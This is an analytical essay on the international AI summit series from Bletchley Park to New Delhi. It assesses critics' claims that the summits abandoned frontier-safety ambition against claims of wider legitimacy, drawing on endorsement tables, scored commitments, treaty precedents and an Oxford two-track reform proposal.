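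India's early drafts could show which of these readings fits the New Delhi text, as well as whether Washington influenced the wording. The experts published their report a week before the EU circulated its nearly final draft. If India's January draft already matched that one, the new findings had no visible effect on the text. If the drafters removed a passage on severe risks during that week, they had considered the subject and decided not to include it.

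## The case that the summits lost their ambition

Many supporters of the Bletchley summit decided after Paris that the series had abandoned its purpose. According to CSIS, civil society groups that had been enthusiastic in 2023 expressed extreme disappointment, and the Future of Life Institute even urged countries not to sign the Paris Statement. The argument behind this verdict has three premises:

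1. The series had a purpose that no other meeting of leaders served.
2. That purpose required hard agreements among the few countries and companies at the frontier of AI.
3. Later hosts replaced it with subjects that other bodies already covered.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for the first premise in his RUSI commentary. He called Bletchley "unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly," the idea that companies might succeed in building artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. He listed three aims for the series: to build a scientific consensus on frontier risk, to give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and to work towards cooperation on dangers that cross borders. The UN, the OECD and the G20 were already working on AI's wider effects on society.

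Transformer's preview of the New Delhi summit argued for the other two premises. Lucia Velasco, a researcher affiliated with the Oxford Martin School, asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far from the frontier. She and her co-authors had proposed splitting the series into a small group for the safety of advanced AI and a broader one for its public uses. In Transformer's view, Bletchley and Seoul had resembled the small group, while Paris and New Delhi moved towards the broad one, whose subjects it called "already well-served by efforts at the UN and elsewhere".

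The first premise was largely true in 2023. The second fits the early summits less well than Transformer suggested, because China was missing from the companies' session at Bletchley and the leaders' session at Seoul. A core group without one of the two countries that build nearly all frontier models could not have settled much. The third is only partly true, because some of the new subjects did lead to something new. Transformer reported that Nick Moës, head of the non-profit The Future Society, criticised the Paris Statement for doing too little about systemic risks but called its observatory on AI's energy use an "important step forward".

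### Verdicts on Paris and New Delhi

Ó hÉigeartaigh described the Paris Statement as "bereft of firm commitments and concrete actions". Yoshua Bengio wrote that "the summit missed this opportunity" to take major risks seriously, according to Axios. In Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

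Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also called Paris a "missed opportunity" in a statement the company published. He said leaders had paid too little attention to keeping democracies ahead in AI, to security risks, and to the economic disruption that very capable systems could cause. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangers, with outside evaluators taking part. Anthropic had already published such a plan, so this rule would have burdened it less than some of its competitors, but it would also have subjected Anthropic to checks that the Seoul summit had left out.

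Transformer exaggerated when it wrote that the Paris summit had ignored Seoul's promises "entirely". In the Paris Statement, governments praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments. One of the summit's five tracks, Trust in AI, also dealt with the network of safety institutes, the scientific report and the companies' safety commitments, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

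Critics were milder about New Delhi, perhaps because they expected less. Before the summit, Transformer wrote that it might be a marginal improvement on Paris, since safety was at least one of its subjects. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried about a "dilution of what was started at Bletchley" and thought the summit should focus on one or two themes instead of seven. Afterwards, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security more urgently than ever, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome".

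### How to check for ambition

"Ambition" can mean little more than grand language, which the Bletchley Declaration had plenty of. Four questions make it easier to check:

- **Specificity:** Does the text name who will do what, and by when?
- **Commitment:** Do the parties firmly promise something that costs them effort, money or freedom?
- **Verification:** Can outsiders find out whether the parties kept the promise?
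- **Follow-up:** Did the parties, or a later summit, return to it?

Each question gets 0 for no, 1 for partly and 2 for yes, so a perfect product scores 8. The scores don't measure how important the subject is, so a firm, well-checked promise about something trivial would also score 8.

### What became of the Seoul threshold promise

The ministers' promise on risk thresholds is the best test of whether the summits lost ambition, because it had a deadline. In the text reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, ministers planned to identify the thresholds, define the capabilities that could create severe risks, and have proposals ready for consideration before the summit in France.

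They could build on their existing list of what an assessor might consider, including a model's safeguards, its foreseeable misuses and the larger systems someone might build it into.

However, the ministers wrote only of a "plan to collaborate" and gave no one the job of writing the proposals. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, made the plan sound firmer in the UK government's announcement: "For countries, we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe." She added that Britain would keep playing the leading role, but her party lost power six weeks later.

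By the end of January 2025 the promise had disappeared from the draft Paris Statement. Transformer, which published the draft, found no mention of thresholds and no plan to develop them later. The final text, as published by Digital Watch, contains neither. The Australian account of the Trust in AI track mentions three other products of Bletchley and Seoul but not the thresholds. Governments may have exchanged proposals in private, but the Statement doesn't mention any.

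Governments promised at Seoul to help decide how much danger was too much. The New Delhi Declaration, which they later endorsed, leaves that decision to companies and national policy. The passage closest to the Seoul promise, in the text reproduced by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks".

Most of the governments that made the promise later endorsed texts that dropped it. Of the 27 countries that endorsed the ministers' statement, 21 signed the Paris statement and 25 endorsed the New Delhi text. France and India, which hosted the next two summits, were among the 27.

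National governments share the blame with the hosts. Any of the 27 governments could have written a proposal in the nine months before Paris and published it there, with or without French help. Even Britain, the Seoul co-host, still had no thresholds of its own in November 2026. Governments were probably already failing to keep the promise before the French organisers left it out.

### The companies' promises in New Delhi

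Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven of the signatories, none of them Chinese. The eleven include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian company Sarvam AI.

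Under the first commitment, the companies will publish anonymous, combined figures on how people use their AI. The Asia Group reports that these are due by the next summit, in June 2027. Under the second, companies and governments will develop data and tests for languages and cultures that existing evaluations neglect. Global Government Forum notes that the companies keep "flexibility" in choosing tools and evaluation methods.

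The Indian organisers had to work to get companies to agree to share usage data. A week before the summit, Abhishek Singh told Transformer that this was still a "work in progress". But the promise required little new from at least one signatory, Anthropic, which had begun publishing such data during the week of the Paris summit. Amodei's statement after Paris had also asked governments to measure AI's economic effects, so the New Delhi summit partly addressed one of his three complaints.

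Russell was kinder about these promises than about the Paris Statement. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," he told Nolan, hoping that they would begin a process leading to binding agreements on safety. Neither commitment leads directly to such agreements, and a company could keep both and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons.

### The scores

The table lists scores for Bletchley's plan for governments to test models before release and for Paris's public interest AI platform. Seoul has two rows because the promises companies made there are the natural comparison for those made in New Delhi.

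| Product | Specificity | Commitment | Verification | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park: testing plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Seoul: ministers' promise on thresholds | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Seoul: companies' safety commitments | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Paris: public interest AI platform | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| New Delhi: companies' impact commitments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

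The reasons for the scores are these:

- **Testing plan:** The participants agreed on the task but not on particular models or dates, and cooperation was voluntary. A government knows whether it has received a model, but the public may not. Follow-up was good, since the British and American institutes went on to test new models together before release.
- **Thresholds:** The ministers named a product and a deadline, which earns full marks for specificity. They hedged the promise, appointed nobody to check it and did not return to it in Paris.
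- **Safety commitments:** Each company was to publish a framework by a set date and hold back a model it could not make safe. That is a costly promise, even though the companies chose their own thresholds. Outsiders can read the frameworks but can't easily tell whether a company follows them. Many companies published one, but several were late.
- **Public interest platform:** Nine countries founded it and it began with $400 million, so it involved real money. The Paris Statement lists its areas of work but sets no targets, and the New Delhi Declaration does not mention it.
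- **Impact commitments:** The usage figures have a deadline, but the language tests are vague. The promises cost little. Anyone will be able to read the figures, though each company decides what to include. Companies are expected to report progress, for example through the G7's reporting process, but the first deadline has not yet arrived.

Reasonable people could differ by a point on most of these scores, so the gap between 3 and 5 means little. The totals do not show a steady decline from Bletchley to New Delhi. The ministers' promise on thresholds has the lowest score, even though its subject is the most ambitious.

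The comparison between the two sets of company promises supports the critics better. At Seoul the companies promised to limit themselves, while in New Delhi they promised to publish statistics and improve their tests. Verification has been incomplete for every summit product from the start, because governments never appointed an outside body to check any of them.

### A different loss: rights and accountability

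Other critics thought the summits had failed, but for reasons that had little to do with frontier safety. In *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025), David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, complained that the Paris Statement did not adequately address existing harms. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said that on protecting fundamental rights, the "signatories just committed to talking more". *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* blamed the "false urgency of the global AI arms race" for pushing the public interest aside in favour of a narrow group of companies.

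The New Delhi summit also disappointed critics. Amnesty International wanted governments to stop harmful uses of AI in predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, and argued that voluntary pledges can't replace enforceable rules, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, described "corporate capture", in which companies gain control of an event's agenda and language. They gave the word "sovereignty" as an example, arguing that it becomes a marketing opportunity for a company when a government builds public services on that company's closed system and cannot audit it.

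These critics agree with Amodei about verification, since both want governments to enforce rules on AI companies, but they disagree about what a better summit would look like. The small meeting of frontier states and developers that Velasco proposed would give the largest companies even more influence over the agenda. Trade unions had already called Bletchley a missed opportunity because it had so few seats for workers, so in their view the series had not declined from a good start.

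### Had Bletchley agreed on anything concrete?

The most obvious objection to the critics is that the summits had little ambition to lose. At Bletchley, governments endorsed a non-binding declaration and postponed discussion of stronger rules. Bletchley's testing plan scores only 5 out of 8, and much of that score reflects what the institutes did afterwards.

The critics can reply that Bletchley's value lay in the process it began. Six months later governments had an interim scientific report, sixteen companies had promised safety frameworks, and leaders were planning a network of institutes. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* judged that the second summit "succeeded in its goal to continue momentum". A first meeting can reasonably be vague if the next one makes its promises more exact, as Seoul did. By this standard the failure came in Paris, when governments missed a deadline.

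This reply is convincing about what happened between Bletchley and Seoul, but it may credit the summit process for what Britain did. Britain hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second within seven months, under the same prime minister. Paris was the first summit without Britain in charge, and the momentum stopped. A process that depends on one government's enthusiasm is fragile, and it might not have produced thresholds even under a more willing host.

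An expert quoted anonymously by Transformer set a much lower standard. This person thought the most important thing was for the series to continue, so that governments would have somewhere to meet if something went badly wrong. The autumn of 2026 was an early test of that idea. After AI agents attacked government systems, Andy Burnham took his proposal for an agreement to the G20 instead of the next AI summit.

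## The case that the summits gained legitimacy

Supporters of the later summits think the series gained a claim to speak for most of the world, which it had lacked at Bletchley Park. AI will change work, schools and public services even in countries that build no frontier models, and a catastrophe caused by such a model would harm those countries too. They argue that rules for AI therefore need the consent of far more governments than the 28 represented at Bletchley Park.

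Governments are more willing to accept rules that address their own problems, which for most are access to AI, skills and jobs. Brookings thought the change of focus in New Delhi reflected "the desire of much of the world to get in on AI" and the fear of being excluded. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing nations were "left out in the cold".

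The argument is compatible with taking frontier risk seriously. A government that has already benefited from international cooperation on AI may be more willing to accept strict rules later, so bringing it in now could help safety in the long run.

### Input and output legitimacy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons why people accept decisions that bind them. A decision has input legitimacy if the people it binds had a say in it, and output legitimacy if it solves their problems. He applied the distinction to the EU in *Governing in Europe* (1999), using Abraham Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" for the first and "government for the people" for the second.

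Either kind can exist without the other. A central bank with unelected governors may control inflation well, and an elected council may consult everyone and still fail to repair the roads.

The summits fit this scheme imperfectly, because their declarations are not binding and governments, not citizens, sign them. A signature from China, Cuba or Saudi Arabia shows what the government accepts but is little evidence of what its people want. Still, the distinction helps to separate two claims that supporters often treat as one: that more countries took part and that the summits did more for them.

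Bletchley had limited input legitimacy, since Britain chose the guests. Its output was easier to identify, because it produced a testing institute and a scientific report that any government could use. New Delhi did better on input, at least by number of signatures. Its output for poorer countries will depend on whether its voluntary projects give them computing power, tools or training they would otherwise lack.

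### Who endorsed each text?

The table sorts the countries on each list by the World Bank's income groups and regions for its 2026 fiscal year. The Bank classes a country as high-income if its national income per person was above $13,935 in 2024, and as low-income if it was $1,135 or less. The table uses the same year's groups for every summit so that a country's reclassification doesn't look like a change in attendance.

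| Countries endorsing | Bletchley Park | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 28 | 10 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| High income | 18 | 10 | 18 | 39 | 49 |
| Upper-middle income | 5 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Lower-middle income | 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 17 |
| Low income | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 10 | 4 | 9 | 33 | 40 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 7 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
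| Latin America and Caribbean | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| South Asia | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| North America | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The figures leave out the EU and other organisations. The World Bank does not list the Vatican, which signed in Paris, and has temporarily not assigned an income group to Ethiopia, which endorsed the New Delhi text.

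The gain looks modest at first. High-income countries' share of the signatories fell only from 64 percent at Bletchley to 54 percent in New Delhi. Sub-Saharan Africa's share stayed at 11 percent, and only three of the world's 25 low-income countries endorsed the New Delhi text.

But these shares understate the change, because all 27 EU members signed separately in New Delhi and only six did at Bletchley, where the EU itself also signed. Outside the EU, high-income countries made up 12 of 22 signatories at Bletchley and 22 of 63 in New Delhi. Latin America and South Asia gained most. All six countries the World Bank counts as South Asian endorsed the New Delhi text.

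The list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs also has large gaps. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, and South Africa, its largest economy, are missing, though both signed in Paris. Pakistan is missing too. Only 28 countries signed at Bletchley, but they included India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, and together they had more than half of the world's people.

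### A text that rivals could sign

The New Delhi list is more impressive for who is on it than for its length. The United States, China and the EU endorsed the declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Russia had not been at Bletchley, and the United States had refused to sign in Paris. These governments have now all accepted the summits as a place to discuss AI, which will help if one of them later wants to negotiate about a dangerous incident.

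An earlier text on AI had similarly broad support, however. In March 2024, nearly two years before the New Delhi summit, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote an American-led resolution with the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" in its title. The resolution dealt mainly with development rather than frontier risk, but it shows that a large group of countries can agree on a text that uses the language of safety.

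Indian officials and scholars saw the wider membership as the main achievement. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said before the summit AI capabilities were increasingly concentrated in a few places and companies, according to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI*. He wanted other countries to have the computing power, data and models to develop AI for their own needs. Varsha Radhakrishnan of CPPR, an Indian think tank, argued that if India didn't help shape global rules, American companies or European regulators would shape them for it.

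Some people outside India agreed. DFRLab judged that countries from Africa, Latin America and Asia were for the first time at the centre of "shaping the tone — if not yet the substance" of AI governance. According to eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade led by the UN's trade and development body, the change began earlier. Its commentary on the Paris summit called the new agenda "not a step back but a leap forward", and praised the attention to jobs, concentrated markets and countries' control over their own transition to AI. That judgement depends partly on treating severe risks as speculative, which was easier to defend in February 2025 than it is now.

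### How much consent does a signature show?

The declaration imposes no obligations, so a government that endorsed it agreed to very little. It may have signed because it supported the text, or only because it saw no reason to offend India.

Radhakrishnan describes the summit as "modular" and "opt-in", meaning that governments could join the projects they liked without accepting the rest. By her figures, far fewer governments joined these projects than endorsed the declaration.

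| New Delhi product | Countries |
|---|---|
| Declaration | 90 |
| Principles on training workers for AI | 24 |
| Charter on wider access to AI resources | 22 |
| Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of testing tools | 22 |
| Alliance on inclusion through AI | 20 |

These projects are voluntary too, yet none attracted more than about a quarter as many countries as the declaration. This suggests that much of the support for the declaration was shallow. But a government may also have no use for a particular project, or may join later. Nigeria is not on the declaration's list but backed the Trusted AI Commons, so a missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement.

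The smaller numbers may be better evidence for India's approach than the 90 signatures. According to Radhakrishnan, countries such as Nigeria or Tanzania could use the Commons to check whether an AI system their government wants to buy treats people fairly. This would help a state without its own testing laboratory, and it concerns safety, although not frontier safety. Although the United States did not join, the Commons has a small secretariat in India and a steering group that meets twice a year, which is more follow-up than most summit promises have had.

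### Who could change the text?

Input legitimacy depends on influence, and attendance is a poor measure of influence. The 300,000 people who came to New Delhi could not have affected the declaration, because the text that the Council of the European Union sent to its members on 10 February was already almost final. It still had placeholders for the number and names of the countries.

The same was true of Paris. According to a notice from the Council of the European Union, EU governments had finished approving the statement four days before the summit opened. In both cases, a government with objections had to raise them before its leader travelled.

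The important influence therefore came earlier, in the working groups and comments on drafts. India, Brazil and Japan co-chaired the safety group, so two of its three chairs came from developing countries. India's Press Information Bureau reported that more than 100 countries engaged with the seven groups. That is a good sign, but "engaged" could mean anything from writing a proposal to joining one video call. The draft of 10 February was marked "revised", so somebody probably commented on an earlier version. A list of those comments would show whether Kenya or Nepal had changed a sentence, or only the United States and the EU had.

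Small countries also need enough staff to take part in seven groups at once. The Global Network Initiative's workshop report *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* warned that without structural support "participation risks becoming symbolic rather than substantive". A panel on the day of the declaration shows the difference between speaking at an event and taking part in the negotiations. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion* (2026) records that ministers from Togo, Indonesia and Egypt discussed what AI could do for developing countries, but Togo is not among the declaration's endorsers.

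People outside government had even less influence. Alanoca and Okolo reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. She raised this on a panel held in a distant room as the last session of the last day. India had opened the summit to the public, but the public had no equivalent of the executives' round table with heads of state.

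### Who gained most?

Companies and the host, India, probably gained more from the New Delhi summit than most poorer countries did. Most of the investment pledged there was for projects in India, while American companies gained customers for chips, cloud services and models. CPPR reports that Linda Griffin of Mozilla warned at the summit that "dependency-oriented partnerships are not true partnerships".

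In *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, the Indian scholars Lele and Pradhan (2026) called for fair participation and accountable voluntary mechanisms, but they also openly called for results "aligned with India's strategic interests".

Britain and France also expected to benefit from hosting, so a host's gain does not make a summit illegitimate. But the declaration promises no money and no specific amount of computing power to countries that have little computing power. Mozambique's government signed it and has so far seen few results. By Scharpf's standard, the series has improved its input legitimacy but has not yet shown much output legitimacy for the new participants.

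### What is the series for?

People who think the summits gained legitimacy and people who think they lost their ambition can agree on most of these facts. They disagree first about what the summits are for. If the purpose is to prevent disasters from frontier AI, ninety signatures on a text that leaves out the danger achieve little. But a text about the fears of a few rich states was a poor start if the summits are meant to give every country a say in how AI develops.

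In the declaration published by the UK government, the Bletchley signatories resolved to continue their cooperation on frontier risk and to "broaden it with further countries". They also supported helping developing countries build AI capacity. The later summits brought in more countries, as promised, but dropped frontier risk as the subject of that cooperation.

Six months after Bletchley, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which has a section on each of the three goals in its title. They named severe risks and also supported AI education, research with developing countries and tests suited to different languages. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the statement. A summit can evidently address both access and catastrophic risk, so Paris and New Delhi did not have to choose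 between them.

### Must breadth cost depth?

The second disagreement is about whether a large group can agree on anything demanding. Suppose each government has a limit, *d*, to how strict a rule it would accept. If all of them must accept the same text by consensus, the most reluctant government determines the result:

strictness of a common text = the smallest of d₁, d₂, …, dₙ

If three governments have limits of 8, 6 and 3, their common text can be no stricter than 3. Adding a fourth government can lower that maximum but cannot raise it.

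The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom developed a more careful version of this idea in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They argued that a group does better if it starts with the governments that want deep cooperation and admits others gradually. Admitting everyone at the start tends to produce weaker rules.

Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that this holds only if every member must accept the same policy. If members can make different promises, the three governments in the example can promise 8, 6 and 3, and a reluctant newcomer who promises 1 does not reduce what the others promise.

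Summit declarations have not consistently become weaker as more governments signed them. At Seoul, 27 governments adopted a stronger text on risk than the ten leaders did, although all ten leaders' governments were among the 27. The Bletchley declaration, signed by 28 countries including China, was stronger than either Seoul text on catastrophic harm. The number of signatories therefore matters less than the position of the most reluctant one and how hard the host presses it.

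In 2025 and 2026, the government that most limited how strict the text could be may well have been the United States. If so, a smaller meeting would not have produced a stricter text, because any useful meeting on frontier AI had to include the Americans. The critics' case for a small group is strong if the newcomers diluted the text, but no published draft shows that they did.

### Can strict rules follow later?

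Supporters of the wider series can point to a treaty that began broad and vague and became stricter. In 1979, 32 countries in Europe and North America, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which dealt with problems such as acid rain. They promised only to try to limit pollution and, as far as possible, reduce it gradually.

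Stricter agreements, called protocols, followed. In 1985 some members promised to cut sulphur emissions to 30 percent below 1980 levels by 1993, but Britain, Poland and the United States did not join. In 1994 a second sulphur protocol set different targets for different countries, based partly on how much pollution the soil and water could absorb, and this time Britain joined. This is close to what we would expect from Gilligan's argument.

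The precedent is encouraging but has limits. Some of the countries that promised the 30 percent cut were already on course to make it, so the treaty does not account for all of the improvement in air quality. Reaching the second protocol also took fifteen years, while METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months.

A larger difference is that members of the 1979 convention named air pollution as the problem and shared a programme for measuring it, so later negotiators had something to make stricter. The New Delhi Declaration does not name the dangers of frontier AI or refer to the scientific report on them. It has many signatories but provides no obvious starting point for a protocol.

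By contrast, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, began as a fairly strict treaty signed by 24 countries and the European Community. China and India joined only in the early 1990s, after richer countries agreed to a fund to help poorer ones comply. Every country eventually joined.

The ozone treaty offered poorer countries money and technology in return for restraint. An AI agreement could offer computing power, training and testing tools to governments that accept rules on dangerous models. No summit has yet tried this. In New Delhi, governments welcomed access without asking for restraint, so wide membership has so far done little to bring strict rules closer.

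### The Oxford proposal for two tracks

*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford Martin School memo written shortly before the Paris summit, contains the most detailed plan for combining breadth and depth. Its main contributors included Lucia Velasco, Robert Trager and Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up its AI Safety Institute. Yoshua Bengio, a Google DeepMind employee and Chinese scholars also contributed, though not all of them necessarily agreed with every recommendation.

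The plan divides each summit in two:

- **Track 1** would be a core group on the governance of advanced AI, which the memo defines much as the Bletchley signatories defined frontier AI. Leading companies could attend as observers. Political declarations would come mainly from this track.
- **Track 2** would be open to many more countries and would cover uses of AI in the public interest. The host would set its agenda.

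The possible members of Track 1 are Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. They would choose hosts from among themselves two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, with a small permanent staff to keep records and track promises. Officials and ministers would also meet between the yearly summits.

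Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that a select group could reach decisions more easily but would have less legitimacy and face criticism as "a small club of rich countries". Thirteen of the fifteen countries on the list are high-income, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Only Track 1 members could host a summit, which would have excluded Switzerland, the next host.

The plan still lacks several things it would need to work, starting with the presence of both the United States and China. Washington rejects global governance of AI but has agreed to a channel with Beijing for incident warnings, so a narrow agenda of testing and incident reports would have the best chance.

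Hosts would also have to give up some control. The memo leaves them "final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a future host could neglect Track 1 much as France neglected the Seoul thresholds. A rule requiring Track 1 to meet every year and report on earlier promises, whatever the host prefers, would prevent this.

Countries outside the core group would need a reason to accept it. The group could offer them a few rotating seats, a right to warnings about dangerous incidents, and a share of the testing tools. It could also report each year to the UN's Global Dialogue, where every country can ask questions. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue in 2026, according to Brookings. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an organisation of developing countries, recommends using the UN panel and Dialogue to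 connect the summits' results with other work on AI.

The last, current and next hosts already consult each other informally, so one part of the plan exists. A permanent staff would be the easiest part to add. Agreeing on the members would be harder, because the memo's criteria, such as national AI capabilities, expert talent and regulation, do not explain why Italy and Spain should have seats but Brazil should not.
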